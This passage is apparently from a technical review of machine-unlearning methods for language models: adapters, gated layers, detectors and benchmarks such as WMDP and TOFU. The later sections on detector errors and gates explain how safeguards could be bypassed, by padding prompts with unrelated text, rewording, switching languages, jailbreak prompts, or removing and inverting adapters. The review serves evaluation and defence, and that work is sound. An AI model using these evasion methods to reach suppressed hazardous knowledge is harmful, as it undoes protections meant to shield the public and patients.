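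WMDP is also a fairly easy test of whether forgetting generalises. The biology forget set consists of papers that the experts used to write the questions, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model has forgotten hazardous material outside that set. Li and colleagues withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions from publication. Models that had unlearned the forget set scored about as low on these as on the published questions, which is encouraging, although both sets of questions were written for the same project.

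*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) finds that MMLU measures more than one ability, and quotes an earlier description of it as "mostly knowledge-driven". A sanitising layer could therefore damage a model's reasoning or writing with little effect on its MMLU score.

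The MMLU average can also hide severe damage to one subject. If a model lost 30 points in virology and nothing elsewhere, its average over 57 subjects would fall by only about half a point. Li and colleagues saw something like this with their method, known as CUT or RMU, which changes some of the model's existing weights. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the MMLU average only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But accuracy dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are introductory.

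### An adapter that edits little-used directions

Wang and colleagues try to avoid this damage by letting their adapter respond only to directions that retained text hardly uses. The adapter starts as the identity $I$, and they look for a change $E$ to add to it. The finished adapter turns a feed-forward network's output $h$ into $(I+E)h$.

First, they run the retained text through the model and collect the activations as the columns of a matrix $H_R$. The eigenvectors of $H_R H_R^{\top}$ are directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the retained activations along that direction. The retained activations therefore have only small components along directions with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$. The matrix $N$ projects onto these directions, and requiring $E = EN$ means the edit acts only on the part of an activation that lies along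 them.

Next, they choose a target for each activation $h$ from the forget set. They use gradient descent to find a small addition $\delta$ that makes the original answer more likely. This gives a reinforcing activation $a = h + \delta$, and the target is its opposite, $-a$. A fixed target limits how far training pushes the activation away from $a$, unlike the terms with a minus sign in Chen and Yang's loss, which have no limit. It also doesn't require the designer to write a replacement answer.

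With the forgotten activations as the columns of $H_F$ and the reinforcing ones as the columns of $A_F$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{E=EN}\; \lVert (I+E)H_F + A_F\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert E\rVert^2 ,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages large edits. It has an exact solution:

$$E = -(H_F + A_F)\,H_F^{\top}N\,\big(H_F H_F^{\top}N + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Because the edit only uses directions with eigenvalues below $\gamma$, its effect on the retained activations obeys

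$$\lVert E H_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert .$$

A two-dimensional case shows both the protection and its cost. Let the retained activation be $(1,0)$, the forgotten one $(1,1)$, the reinforcing one $(1,2)$ and the penalty 1. The retained text uses only the first direction, so $N$ keeps only the second coordinate. The formula gives

$$E = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&-1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I+E = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

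The forgotten activation moves to $(0,-0.5)$, exactly halfway to its target of $(-1,-2)$, and the retained activation stays at $(1,0)$. With one forgotten activation $h$, the edit always covers the fraction

$$\frac{\lVert Nh\rVert^2}{\lVert Nh\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

of the distance to the target. If the forgotten activation had been $(1,0)$, then $Nh$ would be zero and the adapter could not move it at all. A hospital may run into this limit, because notes about patients who withdraw consent look much like the notes it wants to keep.

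The bound applies only to the retain set. Suppose a harmless fact outside that set produces the activation $(0,1)$. The adapter moves it to $(-1,-0.5)$, the same distance it moves the forgotten activation. The bound also limits changes to activations at the adapter, but users care about the model's answers, and later blocks can amplify small changes.

The edited matrix in this example is also invertible, so the adapter suppresses information without deleting any.

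On the smallest TOFU task, solving for $E$ took only 5.5% of the total time, and finding the unused directions and the targets took most of the rest. Wang and colleagues also built a low-rank version that finds $E$ by gradient descent and uses far fewer parameters.

### Results on invented authors

The main TOFU test was to remove knowledge of two authors from Phi-1.5B, a small language model. Wang and colleagues also tested where to put the adapters by editing six early, middle or late blocks, and the table includes these results. The standard version edits the middle six.

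| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forgotten authors | ROUGE-L, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| Retrained | 1.000 | 0.499 | 0.438 | 0.932 |
| Adapters in blocks 10–15 | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| Low-rank adapters in blocks 10–15 | 0.042 | 0.529 | 0.399 | 0.924 |
| Adapters in blocks 1–6 | 0.029 | 0.458 | 0.392 | 0.672 |
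| Adapters in blocks 18–23 | 0.006 | 0.517 | 0.655 | 0.920 |

The adapters barely harmed the model's knowledge of the other authors, and they stopped it from reciting the answers it was meant to forget. The standard version suppressed those answers too strongly, with a ROUGE-L score well below the retrained model's. The low-rank version's score was closer to the retrained model's.

The forget quality of 0.054 is less impressive. It just passes the 0.05 threshold, but the test used only 40 questions. The p-values imply that the largest gap between the sanitised and retrained models' truth ratios was about 0.30, compared with 0.40 before the adapters were added. So the model stopped producing the right answers, but its preference for them over wrong ones changed much less.

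When the model had to forget ten authors, forget quality, which is a p-value, fell to 0.00000026. The larger number of questions explains the fall by itself, because with 200 questions that p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.28, slightly smaller than before. Wang and colleagues instead take such low scores as a sign that forgetting more authors is much harder.

Other methods have scored far better on this measure. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Wang and colleagues' adapter scored 0.027 on a Llama 2 model of the same size. The 2024 method trains a small assistant model on the material to be forgotten, then subtracts the assistant's token scores from the main model's.

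### Where to put the layer and what to retain

Adapters in the first six blocks badly damaged the model's answers about the retained authors, with ROUGE-L falling from 0.929 to 0.672. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because an early change passes through every later block and spreads. Adapters in late blocks were harmless but ineffective. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last few blocks leave too little room to intervene. Another possible explanation is that by block 18 the residual stream, which these adapters do not filter, already contains the answer.

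Some designs work better outside the middle layers. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) got their best results from adapters in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, which has 32. They train the adapters on the model's final output, so training can correct side effects that appear in later blocks. Wang and colleagues' formula cannot, because it works on one layer's activations at a time. The models and tasks also differed, so a designer should probably test several positions.

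The projection's threshold $\gamma$ mattered little. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, lowered ROUGE-L on the retained authors only from 0.923 to 0.908. Removing the projection altogether caused a substantial loss of both utility and retained answers, and also worsened forget quality.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of general Wikipedia text in the retain set. Moderate cuts made little difference. With far fewer samples, utility and accuracy on retained authors declined, while forgetting stayed about the same. A developer who measured only forgetting would therefore not notice that the retain set was too small.

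This test may understate the problem because TOFU's questions about real authors and world facts are a narrow sample of general knowledge, and the retain set contained the authors that the model had to remember. A retain set used in practice might miss whole subjects.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

On WMDP, the same adapter did much more damage. The table gives Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy before and after sanitising. ELM is Gandikota and colleagues' method. The last two rows both show results for RMU, tested by different groups.

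| Method | Tested by | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space adapter | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 33.8 | 60.8 → 48.7 |
| Null-space adapter, low-rank | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 35.8 | 44.5 → 33.1 | 60.8 → 49.3 |
| ELM | Gandikota and colleagues | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| RMU | Gandikota and colleagues | 64.4 → 30.5 | 44.3 → 27.3 | 58.5 → 57.5 |
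| RMU | Wang and colleagues | 64.5 → 40.9 | 44.5 → 30.4 | 60.8 → 42.4 |

Of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the null-space adapter removed about 70% on hazardous biology and a third on general knowledge (MMLU). ELM removed 88% on hazardous biology and 6% on MMLU. The MMLU figures may not be fully comparable, because Wang and colleagues say they focused on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where damage is most likely.

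The weak protection of general knowledge fits the two-dimensional example. The retain set for this test was text from Wikipedia. Many of the directions that MMLU's academic questions depend on probably looked unused in that text, so the adapter could edit them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their null-space adapter offers a better trade-off than RMU, but they compared it with their own run of RMU, which scored only 42.4% on MMLU. Gandikota and colleagues tested the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released, which scored 57.5% and removed more of the sensitive knowledge. The adapter does worse than that version on all three measures. RMU probably needs careful tuning, and a comparison with a poorly tuned version is weak evidence that the adapter is better.

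The null-space adapter lowered MMLU less on a larger model, Yi-34B, which has 34 billion parameters. The score fell from 72.6% to 71.0%. The adapter also removed less hazardous knowledge from this model, with accuracy on hazardous biology questions falling from 75.3% to 45.2%, still far above guessing.

### Training a model to answer like a novice

ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory, gives the model a different target: to write about a hazardous subject as a novice would. Gandikota and colleagues take passages from the forget set and compute the original model's next-token probabilities three times. One run has no introduction, another begins with a statement that the writer is an expert on the subject, and another with a statement that the writer is a novice. They then combine the results into a target distribution for each token $w$:

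$$P_{\text{target}}(w) \;\propto\; P(w)\left(\frac{P(w\mid\text{novice})}{P(w\mid\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a technical term and an everyday word. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The expert introduction changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice introduction changes them to 0.4 and 0.6. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and the everyday word gets $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$. Scaling these weights to sum to 1 gives target probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the everyday word is more likely than it was with the novice introduction.

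Low-rank adapters (rank 4) learn to reproduce this target on the forget set and the original model's predictions on a retain set. Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ very high, at 500. Taken literally, the formula then gives nearly all the probability to the token with the highest ratio of novice to expert probability, even if that token is odd in context.

Perhaps for this reason, smaller models trained only on these two objectives wrote gibberish about hazardous topics, so the researchers added a third objective to make the text fluent. They appended a stock remark to a hazardous prompt, such as a comment that the subject is harmful and a suggestion to discuss something more cheerful. They generated a continuation with the formula and trained the adapters to produce it. Models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as fluent without this step.

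The retain objective was essential. Without it, Zephyr-7B's score fell to 24.3% on hazardous biology, but also to 23.6% on MMLU. Training only small adapters also protected general knowledge, because an adapter has less capacity to change the model. When Gandikota and colleagues instead trained all the weights in the chosen layers on the same objectives, the biology score fell further than with adapters, to 25.4%, but MMLU fell to 45.2%.

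ELM also worked on larger models. It lowered Llama3-70B's accuracy from 82.4% to 33.7% on hazardous biology and from 77.7% to 75.2% on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on closely related harmless subjects fell slightly, which Gandikota and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

### The quality of the answers

A multiple-choice score doesn't measure the quality of the text a user would read. Wang and colleagues print some of the answers Phi-1.5B gave after forgetting two TOFU authors. Asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the model wrote "I can't reliably the birthplace." When asked what inspired another author's book, it wrote a sentence that broke off in the middle of his name. Asked for two of Al-Kuwaiti's books, it gave two wrong titles in a confused sentence about students. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several answers are incomplete or incoherent, and say that the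 examples don't establish the quality of the responses.

Gandikota and colleagues tried to measure fluency by letting the sanitised model write freely in response to WMDP questions, then using a separate language model to score how predictable the text was. Lower scores mean more predictable text. Zephyr-7B scored 6.0 before sanitising, 10.9 with ELM and 24.8 with RMU.

Predictable text isn't necessarily good, though. One experiment replaced parts of ELM's training signal with random material, and the printed sample consists of the non-word "crefactor" repeated with numbers. That version scored 9.5, better than ELM itself. ELM's own answers are grammatical but often bizarre. A question about a protein made by the Epstein–Barr virus led to a ramble about computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*.

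A clinician would easily spot nonsense like this, but a plausible false date of birth is more dangerous. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed an adapter specifically to prevent such inventions. It changes how much the model attends to particular tokens.

The method first estimates each token's importance by hiding it and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about the answer changes. Names and specific terms usually matter most. For text in the forget set, the method multiplies the attention weights on important tokens by $1-\lambda$, then rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for "hairdresser" and 0.3 and 0.2 for two neutral words, $\lambda = 0.8$ reduces the first to 0.1, and rescaling gives about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33.

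The adapters, which have about 12 million weights, learn to reproduce these altered patterns. On retained text they learn the reverse, giving slightly more attention to important tokens. The training does not specify what the model should write about a forgotten author. Tan and colleagues expect that, without access to the facts, it will refuse or say very little.

The researchers tested the method on a Llama 2 model that had to forget five of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. ROUGE-L on those authors fell to 0.16. Accuracy on the other invented authors rose six points to 76%, perhaps because the adapters were also trained on some retained examples. Accuracy on real-world facts fell three points to 80%. GPT-4 judged that none of the answers about the forgotten authors repeated the forgotten content or invented a substitute. When the researchers reworded, altered or added noise to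 the questions, 5% to 7% of answers were invented.

These rates use a narrow definition that counts an answer as invented only if it is false but makes sense, so garbled text doesn't count. One printed answer, about an author's date of birth, starts normally and then turns into garbage. When asked where Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied "Nobody knows." This avoids naming a false city, but it isn't true, since the original model had learned that she was born in Brussels.

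The method scored only 0.17 on forget quality, while the assistant-model method from 2024 scored 0.89 in the same test. But the 2024 method produced an invented answer, that Desmet was born in London. Tan and colleagues argue that forget quality is the wrong goal where invented answers are harmful, and this seems right. A model with no training data about an author will often produce invented facts, so imitating a retrained model can mean inventing facts too. A hospital would probably prefer a refusal, even though a pattern of refusals can reveal what a developer tried to remove.

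Forget-quality scores from different papers should not be ranked against each other. Gradient ascent scored 0.23 in Tan and colleagues' test with five authors and about 0.00000000000003 in Wang and colleagues' test with ten, both on Llama 2 models. The number of questions explains part of this difference, but the gap between the truth-ratio distributions must also have been much larger in the second test.

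Tan and colleagues describe their result as suppression of behaviour, and accept that the model may retain traces of the knowledge. They expect the method to work best on clean, factual text. The important tokens were harder to identify in a second benchmark of web pages, code and email. Clinical notes, with their abbreviations and fragments, may cause the same difficulty.

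## Experiments with layers that act only on selected inputs

Wang and colleagues' null-space adapter cost Zephyr-7B 12 points on general knowledge, partly because it can edit any activation that reaches it, whatever the question is about. A gated layer tries to leave most inputs alone. It combines a detector, which estimates whether an input touches the forbidden subject, with an edit that takes effect only if it does:

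$$h' = h + g(h)\,f(h).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $f(h)$ is the edit and $g(h)$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 leaves the activation and the model's output unchanged, and a gate of 1 applies the edit in full.

Some papers use the word "gate" for a component that does not depend on the input. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) trains a value $\gamma$ for each chosen neuron and multiplies the neuron's output by $1-\gamma$. These values stay the same for every prompt, so a question about poetry passes through the same weakened neurons as a question about the forgotten topic.

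### Training the gate and the edit together

In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) arrived at gating by examining models whose weights they had changed. They taught language models about TOFU's invented authors, then used two methods based on gradient ascent to make the models forget some of those authors. Before unlearning, the activations for authors to be forgotten, retained authors and never-seen authors looked alike. Afterwards, the forgotten authors formed their own cluster, although a model that had lost the knowledge should treat them like authors it had never seen. The researchers also put an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, in the same prompt as a question about material on the forget list, such as who wrote a particular book. The models then did worse on the ordinary question too. They had apparently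 learned to recognise the material they were meant to forget and to answer badly whenever it appeared.

Gated representation unlearning (GRUN), the method Ren and colleagues built on this finding, gives the two jobs to separate components. The edit is

$$f(h) = R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where $R$ and $W$ are matrices with only four rows. $Rh$ reads four coordinates of the activation, $Wh+b$ supplies new values for them, and $R^{\top}$ carries the difference back into the full activation. The gate is a linear classifier or a small network. Both parts train at once on the loss

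$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \mathrm{CE}\big(g(h),\,y\big),$$

where the label $y$ is 1 for the forget set and 0 for the retain set, and CE is the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier. $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ can come from any existing unlearning method. The layer acts on the last token of the prompt, which has drawn on the rest of the text through attention, at three places in the second half of the model. It adds less than 0.05% to the model's size, and training takes less than a tenth of the time needed to fine-tune all the weights.

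The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) after it had to forget ten authors. "Other questions" is the average score on questions about the retained authors, real authors and world facts.

| Unlearning loss | Forgotten authors, all weights → GRUN | Other questions, all weights → GRUN |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.703 → 0.843 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.201 → 0.020 | 0.751 → 0.886 |
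| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.023 → 0.021 | 0.672 → 0.905 |

With every loss, the gated version did much less damage to other answers. The scores on forgotten authors are far below the 0.36 that a Llama 2 model scored before it was trained on text about any of them, so these models over-forget. With the "I don't know" loss, the models also retain some of this knowledge. They declined to give the original answers but still assigned them an average length-adjusted probability of 0.26 on Llama and 0.57 on Mistral-7B.

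The gate worked less well on hazardous knowledge. With RMU's loss, GRUN lowered Llama's WMDP biology score from 69.6% to 37.2%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary RMU. On Mistral, GRUN lowered the score less than ordinary RMU did, to 29.3% compared with 25.6%. MMLU scores fell by 3.4 points on Llama and 4.6 on Mistral, about as much as with ordinary RMU. A gate that stayed closed on MMLU questions would not have changed these scores, so it must have been at least partly open for many harmless questions.

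### Detectors outside the model

An earlier design both selected and altered prompts at the model's input. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate small language model to classify prompts. If it flags a prompt, the system corrupts the first number in each token's embedding before the main model reads it. The developer needs to tune only the strength of the corruption, by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and moving towards whichever brings the answers closer to those expected of a model without the knowledge.

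On Zephyr-7B, the method reduced the WMDP biology score from 64.2% to 24.7%, the level of random guessing, and left the MMLU score unchanged at 58.9%. The same strength worked on models of up to 236 billion parameters. The method could also remove one subject without affecting a neighbouring one. When Liu and colleagues used it to remove economics, accuracy in economics fell from 58.1% to 20.6%, while accuracy in econometrics stayed at 47.4%. When they used RMU instead to remove law, accuracy in jurisprudence fell from 74.1% to 37.0%.

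The noise is not specific to pathogens or economics. The model fails because it can no longer process the question properly, and only the classifier limits the failures to those topics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that with an accurate classifier, a stock refusal would already reduce the risk. They prefer noise because a model that had never been trained on the data would be unlikely to give a stock refusal.

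Their classifier needs examples of what to keep. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, wanted a detector that needs only the forget set. Their system, O3, learns what the forgotten material looks like and treats everything else as unfamiliar:

1. They take RoBERTa, a small language model, and train an adapter for it on 80% of the forget set. It learns to give a text with some words hidden a similar representation to the full text, and a different one from other texts.
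2. At each layer, they score a new input by its distance from the forget set's average, allowing for how widely the set is spread, and by its similarity to the closest forgotten example.
3. They fit a sphere around the forget set's scores.
4. They convert an input's distance from the sphere's surface into a weight $w(x)$, using the remaining 20% of the forget set to help calibrate it.

The weight $w(x)$ scales the output of a low-rank adapter in the main model, so an adapted layer computes $Wh + w(x)\,BAh$. Gao and colleagues train the adapter to give refusals or random answers. The detector adds 5.6% to the computation.

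It was worst at separating authors to be forgotten from authors to be kept, with an AUROC between 0.925 and 0.978. For separating forgotten authors from general facts, the AUROC was at least 0.991. When the whole system was tested on Llama 2, three removal requests reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions from 85.3% to 15.5%, but accuracy on retained authors only from 85.8% to 84.9%.

A gradual weight mattered in one experiment. When Gao and colleagues had to remove four school subjects, switching the adapter fully on or off left 38.0% accuracy on the forgotten questions, compared with 9.3% for the gradual version. Their published formula for the weight is puzzling, however. It is

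$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(10\,(1 - |p - p'|)\big),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ lie between 0 and 1. The expression in the outer brackets is never negative, so the weight is never below 0.5, and even a wholly unrelated question would get half the edit. Accuracy on real authors and world facts barely changed, so either the code uses a different formula or half the edit does little harm there.

### Turning down features with a sparse autoencoder

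A third design builds its detector from the model's own activations. A single number in an activation usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activation as a combination of many more "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder computes feature strengths $a_1(h), a_2(h), \dots$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

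$$\hat h = b + \sum_j a_j(h)\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Because each feature is active on only a small share of text, people can often tell what it responds to, such as mentions of viruses.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features on an early layer of Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter model. They look for features with a much higher average squared strength on the forget set than on the retain set, and keep up to about 20. For each input they then compute the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active. If the share is above a threshold, they set all the chosen features to a large negative value $-c$ on every token:

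$$h' = h - \sum_{j\in S}\big(c + a_j(h)\big)\,v_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features. With $c = 500$, a feature of strength 8 moves the activation 508 units against its direction, so this goes far beyond switching the feature off. Once the autoencoder exists, the method needs no further gradient training, only a pass over the data to choose features and set the threshold.

An earlier method by Farrell and colleagues suppressed features wherever they were active, without first judging the whole input. Muhamed and colleagues found that doing this strongly removed the hazardous knowledge but also lowered MMLU accuracy. With the input-level gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% of its original value. The score on hazardous biology fell to 29.6%, compared with 59.2% for Farrell and colleagues' method and 50.0% for RMU. These figures cover only questions that the original model answered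 correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, so the original model scores 100% by construction and the results aren't comparable with other WMDP results.

The test of side effects was also lenient. For hazardous biology, the researchers used MMLU questions from history, geography, computer science and human ageing. For cybersecurity, they replaced computer science with biology. Each test therefore left out the harmless subject closest to the one they were removing, where a gate is most likely to open by mistake. The same gap affects the results for a variant in which they chose features by searching the features' descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". This variant beat RMU, but it presumably blocks a good deal of ordinary biology.

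Muhamed and colleagues did test closely related material on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and the Harry Potter books. When they made the model forget the books, its score for knowledge of them fell from 33.9 to 1.8, and its score on a fan encyclopedia rose slightly. Its score for reciting passages word for word fell much less, from 15.8 to 8.7. For the news articles, they had lowered the threshold to catch more recitation, but still removed only 44% of it. Many passages of a novel probably contain too few of the chosen features to open the gate.

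### Detector errors

How much a detector's errors matter depends on how rare the sensitive queries are. Suppose one query in 1,000 is sensitive, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 queries:

| | Gate opens | Gate stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sensitive queries | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 ordinary queries | 99.9 | 9,890.1 |

The gate opens about 109 times, and fewer than one in eleven of those interventions is correct. The other 100 or so affect people with ordinary questions, who get a refusal or a garbled answer. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the interventions to be correct.

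Not all published detectors are designed for rates that low. Muhamed and colleagues set their threshold so that 5% of the retained text exceeds it. If users' queries resembled that text, the gate would open needlessly about 500 times in 10,000 queries. AUROC is a poor guide to this problem because it ignores how common each kind of query is. Liu and colleagues' classifier raised no false alarms on TOFU, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the test. Even zero false alarms in 1,000 independent prompts would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or 30 needless interventions for every 9.5 correct ones.

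The half query that gets through also understates the risk from a determined attacker. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who notices which wordings work should do better than that.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the sensitive queries but also flags more ordinary ones, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A gradual gate makes the exact setting matter less because it edits borderline inputs only weakly, though this may let a sensitive answer through.

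### Successive removal requests

Methods that change the weights work poorly for successive removal requests, because each update can undo earlier ones or further damage the model. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* tries to prevent this by keeping each new update orthogonal to stored gradients from earlier requests. With added layers, a developer can instead fuse the layers into one, as Chen and Yang do, or keep them separate and choose among them for each input.

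Ren and colleagues train a separate gate and edit for each removal request, then add up the results and multiply the sum by a coefficient that shrinks as requests accumulate. Over six requests, this preserved other answers much better than changing the weights did. The shrinking coefficient could become a problem after more requests, because a question about one forgotten author should open only one gate, and each new request weakens that author's edit.

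O3, a method by Gao and colleagues, uses one low-rank adapter for all requests to forget, but penalises overlap between the directions the adapter uses for the new request and for the previous one. In a task of classifying users' requests, the penalty raised accuracy on retained examples from 21.8% to 97.0%. Each request to forget has its own detector, which produces a weight, and the highest weight sets how strongly the adapter acts. After five requests to forget two authors each, O3 answered 17.0% of questions about the forgotten authors correctly and 85.2% of those about retained authors. The better of two competing methods, which both change the model's own weights, scored 54.2% and 75.2%.

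More detectors also mean more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary queries, independently of the others, ten detectors will together flag 9.6% of them and 100 will flag 63%. A hospital that added a detector for every patient who withdrew consent would soon have an unusable system unless each detector had an extremely low false alarm rate.

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of successive removal so far, and covers models that take both images and text. It contains 5,105 images and 15,414 questions about 127 well-known people, films, buildings and other subjects, divided into four tasks, A to D, for models to forget in turn. The paper's own method, LUMoE, trains a separate low-rank adapter for each task to refuse that task's questions. A large commercial model acts as a router by identifying the subject of each question. The system then looks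 up the subject's name in the lists of forgotten subjects and loads the matching adapter.

The table shows results for task A on a seven-billion-parameter model. Forgetting measures how well the model refuses questions about forgotten subjects, and utility measures how well it answers questions about retained ones. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Score on task A | After A | After B | After C | After D |
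|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Forgetting | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | Utility | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Refusal training, no router | Forgetting | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| | Utility | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| LUMoE | Forgetting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Utility | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Gradient ascent eventually destroyed the model's ability to answer anything. Its low forgetting score reflects nonsense more than leaked facts, because the score counts only proper refusals. Refusal training without a router is a fairer comparison. It kept producing refusals, but for more and more questions about retained subjects as well. LUMoE's scores stay the same because later adapters do not alter earlier ones. Its adapters can also be crude, since the router keeps them from acting on other questions.

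The result depends heavily on the router. Li and colleagues replaced it with two smaller open models, which were right 97.1% and 98% of the time on average. Utility did not change on three of the tasks, but on task B it fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one model and 0.73 with the other. A router can therefore have a low average error rate but still fail often on a few subjects. Matching a question to its task takes about two seconds, and loading an adapter takes about four more.

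When LUMoE's router is unsure, it sends the question to the original model without any adapter. This protects utility, but a hospital would probably want the opposite default. The router's list of forgotten subjects is also a privacy problem, because a hospital's list would contain the patients who had asked to be forgotten. O3 has a less obvious version of this problem, because its detector compares each input with stored representations of the forgotten examples.

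### What the gate can miss

When the gate stays shut, the original model answers with all its knowledge intact, so an attacker only has to get past the detector. Simple rewording did not do this in the published tests. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions about forgotten authors, GRUN's ROUGE-L scores stayed at or below 0.044. LUMoE's forgetting score was above 0.95 for most reworded questions and fell by at most 0.05 under a standard set of jailbreak prompts. But a paraphrased question about an author normally still contains the author's name. A question that identifies a patient by ward, age and an unusual illness would be a harder test.

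Padding a question with unrelated text may evade the gate better than paraphrasing it. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' variants, the gate opens when the chosen features are active on more than 60% of tokens. If they are active on 40 tokens of a 50-token question, the share is 80% and the gate opens. Adding 150 tokens of unrelated text that activate none of them lowers the share to 20%, so the gate stays closed. Liu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their classifier, which reads only the beginning or end of a long prompt. They suggest checking the prompt in overlapping pieces and flagging it if any piece looks sensitive. This would also raise more false alarms, because each piece could trigger one.

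Several of these gates also open or stay closed before the model has written anything. GRUN edits only the last token of the prompt, so its gate might not open for a request to list writers from Brussels, even if the model then names an author it was meant to forget.

The detector may also miss questions in other languages. Qiu and colleagues list uneven effects across languages among the open problems of unlearning. The GRUN, O3, embedding-corruption and autoencoder experiments all trained or calibrated their detectors on English datasets. The main model may be able to give the same fact in French, and nothing in the training ensures that the gate opens for a French question about it. An easy test would be to translate the forget set and measure how often the gate opens.

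Better training cannot solve the problem of facts with both safe and unsafe uses. If a student of vaccines and someone planning an attack type the same question about how a virus enters human cells, the activation is the same and so is $g(h)$. The developer has to block the answer for both, allow it for both, or use information about who is asking, which the layer does not have. The hospital has the same problem because a patient who withdraws consent for training may still be receiving treatment there, and a gate that opens at their name would also spoil the notes their doctor needs.

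## Recovery tests on suppressed knowledge

A separate sanitising layer, however it is trained, does not protect a model from someone who has its files. Almudévar and Ortega do not claim to protect against outsiders who can see the weights or raw activations, and removing the null-space adapter of Wang and colleagues restores the original model.

Neither paper reports a relearning test, but Wang and colleagues ran a membership inference test on a model that had to forget two invented authors. The score rose from 0.439 to 0.637 with the adapter. A higher score means the forgotten examples look more like text the model never saw. They treat this as supplementary evidence and give no score for a retrained model. They ran the test with the adapter in place, so the result does not apply to someone who can remove it.

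### Merging the layer into the weights

Engineers can often merge a linear layer into the weights next to it. The last step of a feed-forward network multiplies an inner activation $a$ by a weight matrix $V$, and Wang and colleagues' adapter multiplies the result by $U$. Leaving out constant terms,

$$U(Va) = (UV)\,a,$$

so a developer who stores $UV$ in place of $V$ gets the same outputs with no separate part to remove.

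Sharing only the merged file doesn't help with a public model such as Zephyr-7B, because an outsider can download the original. The hospital's fine-tuned model is not public, so its partner would never receive $V$ and would have to recover the patients' details from $UV$.

But merging doesn't destroy those details. If $U$ is invertible, anyone who knew it could compute $V$ exactly from $UV$. In the low-rank version for seven-billion-parameter models, $UV$ differs from $V$ by a matrix of rank at most 32, while $V$ can have a rank in the thousands, so most of $V$ remains.

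Merging could reduce the protection that Almudévar and Ortega's layer provides. A developer could merge the standard linear version into the final classifier, but the model would then compute class scores directly from the unfiltered activation, without producing a filtered one. Merging would also save little time, since Almudévar and Ortega measured a delay of only about a microsecond per image.

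Some layers cannot be merged into a single matrix. Almudévar and Ortega's forget-only version contains a nonlinear step, and gated layers, such as those of Ren and colleagues, vary the strength of the edit with each input.

A merged model is an ordinary model with edited weights, and researchers have run many recovery tests on those.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

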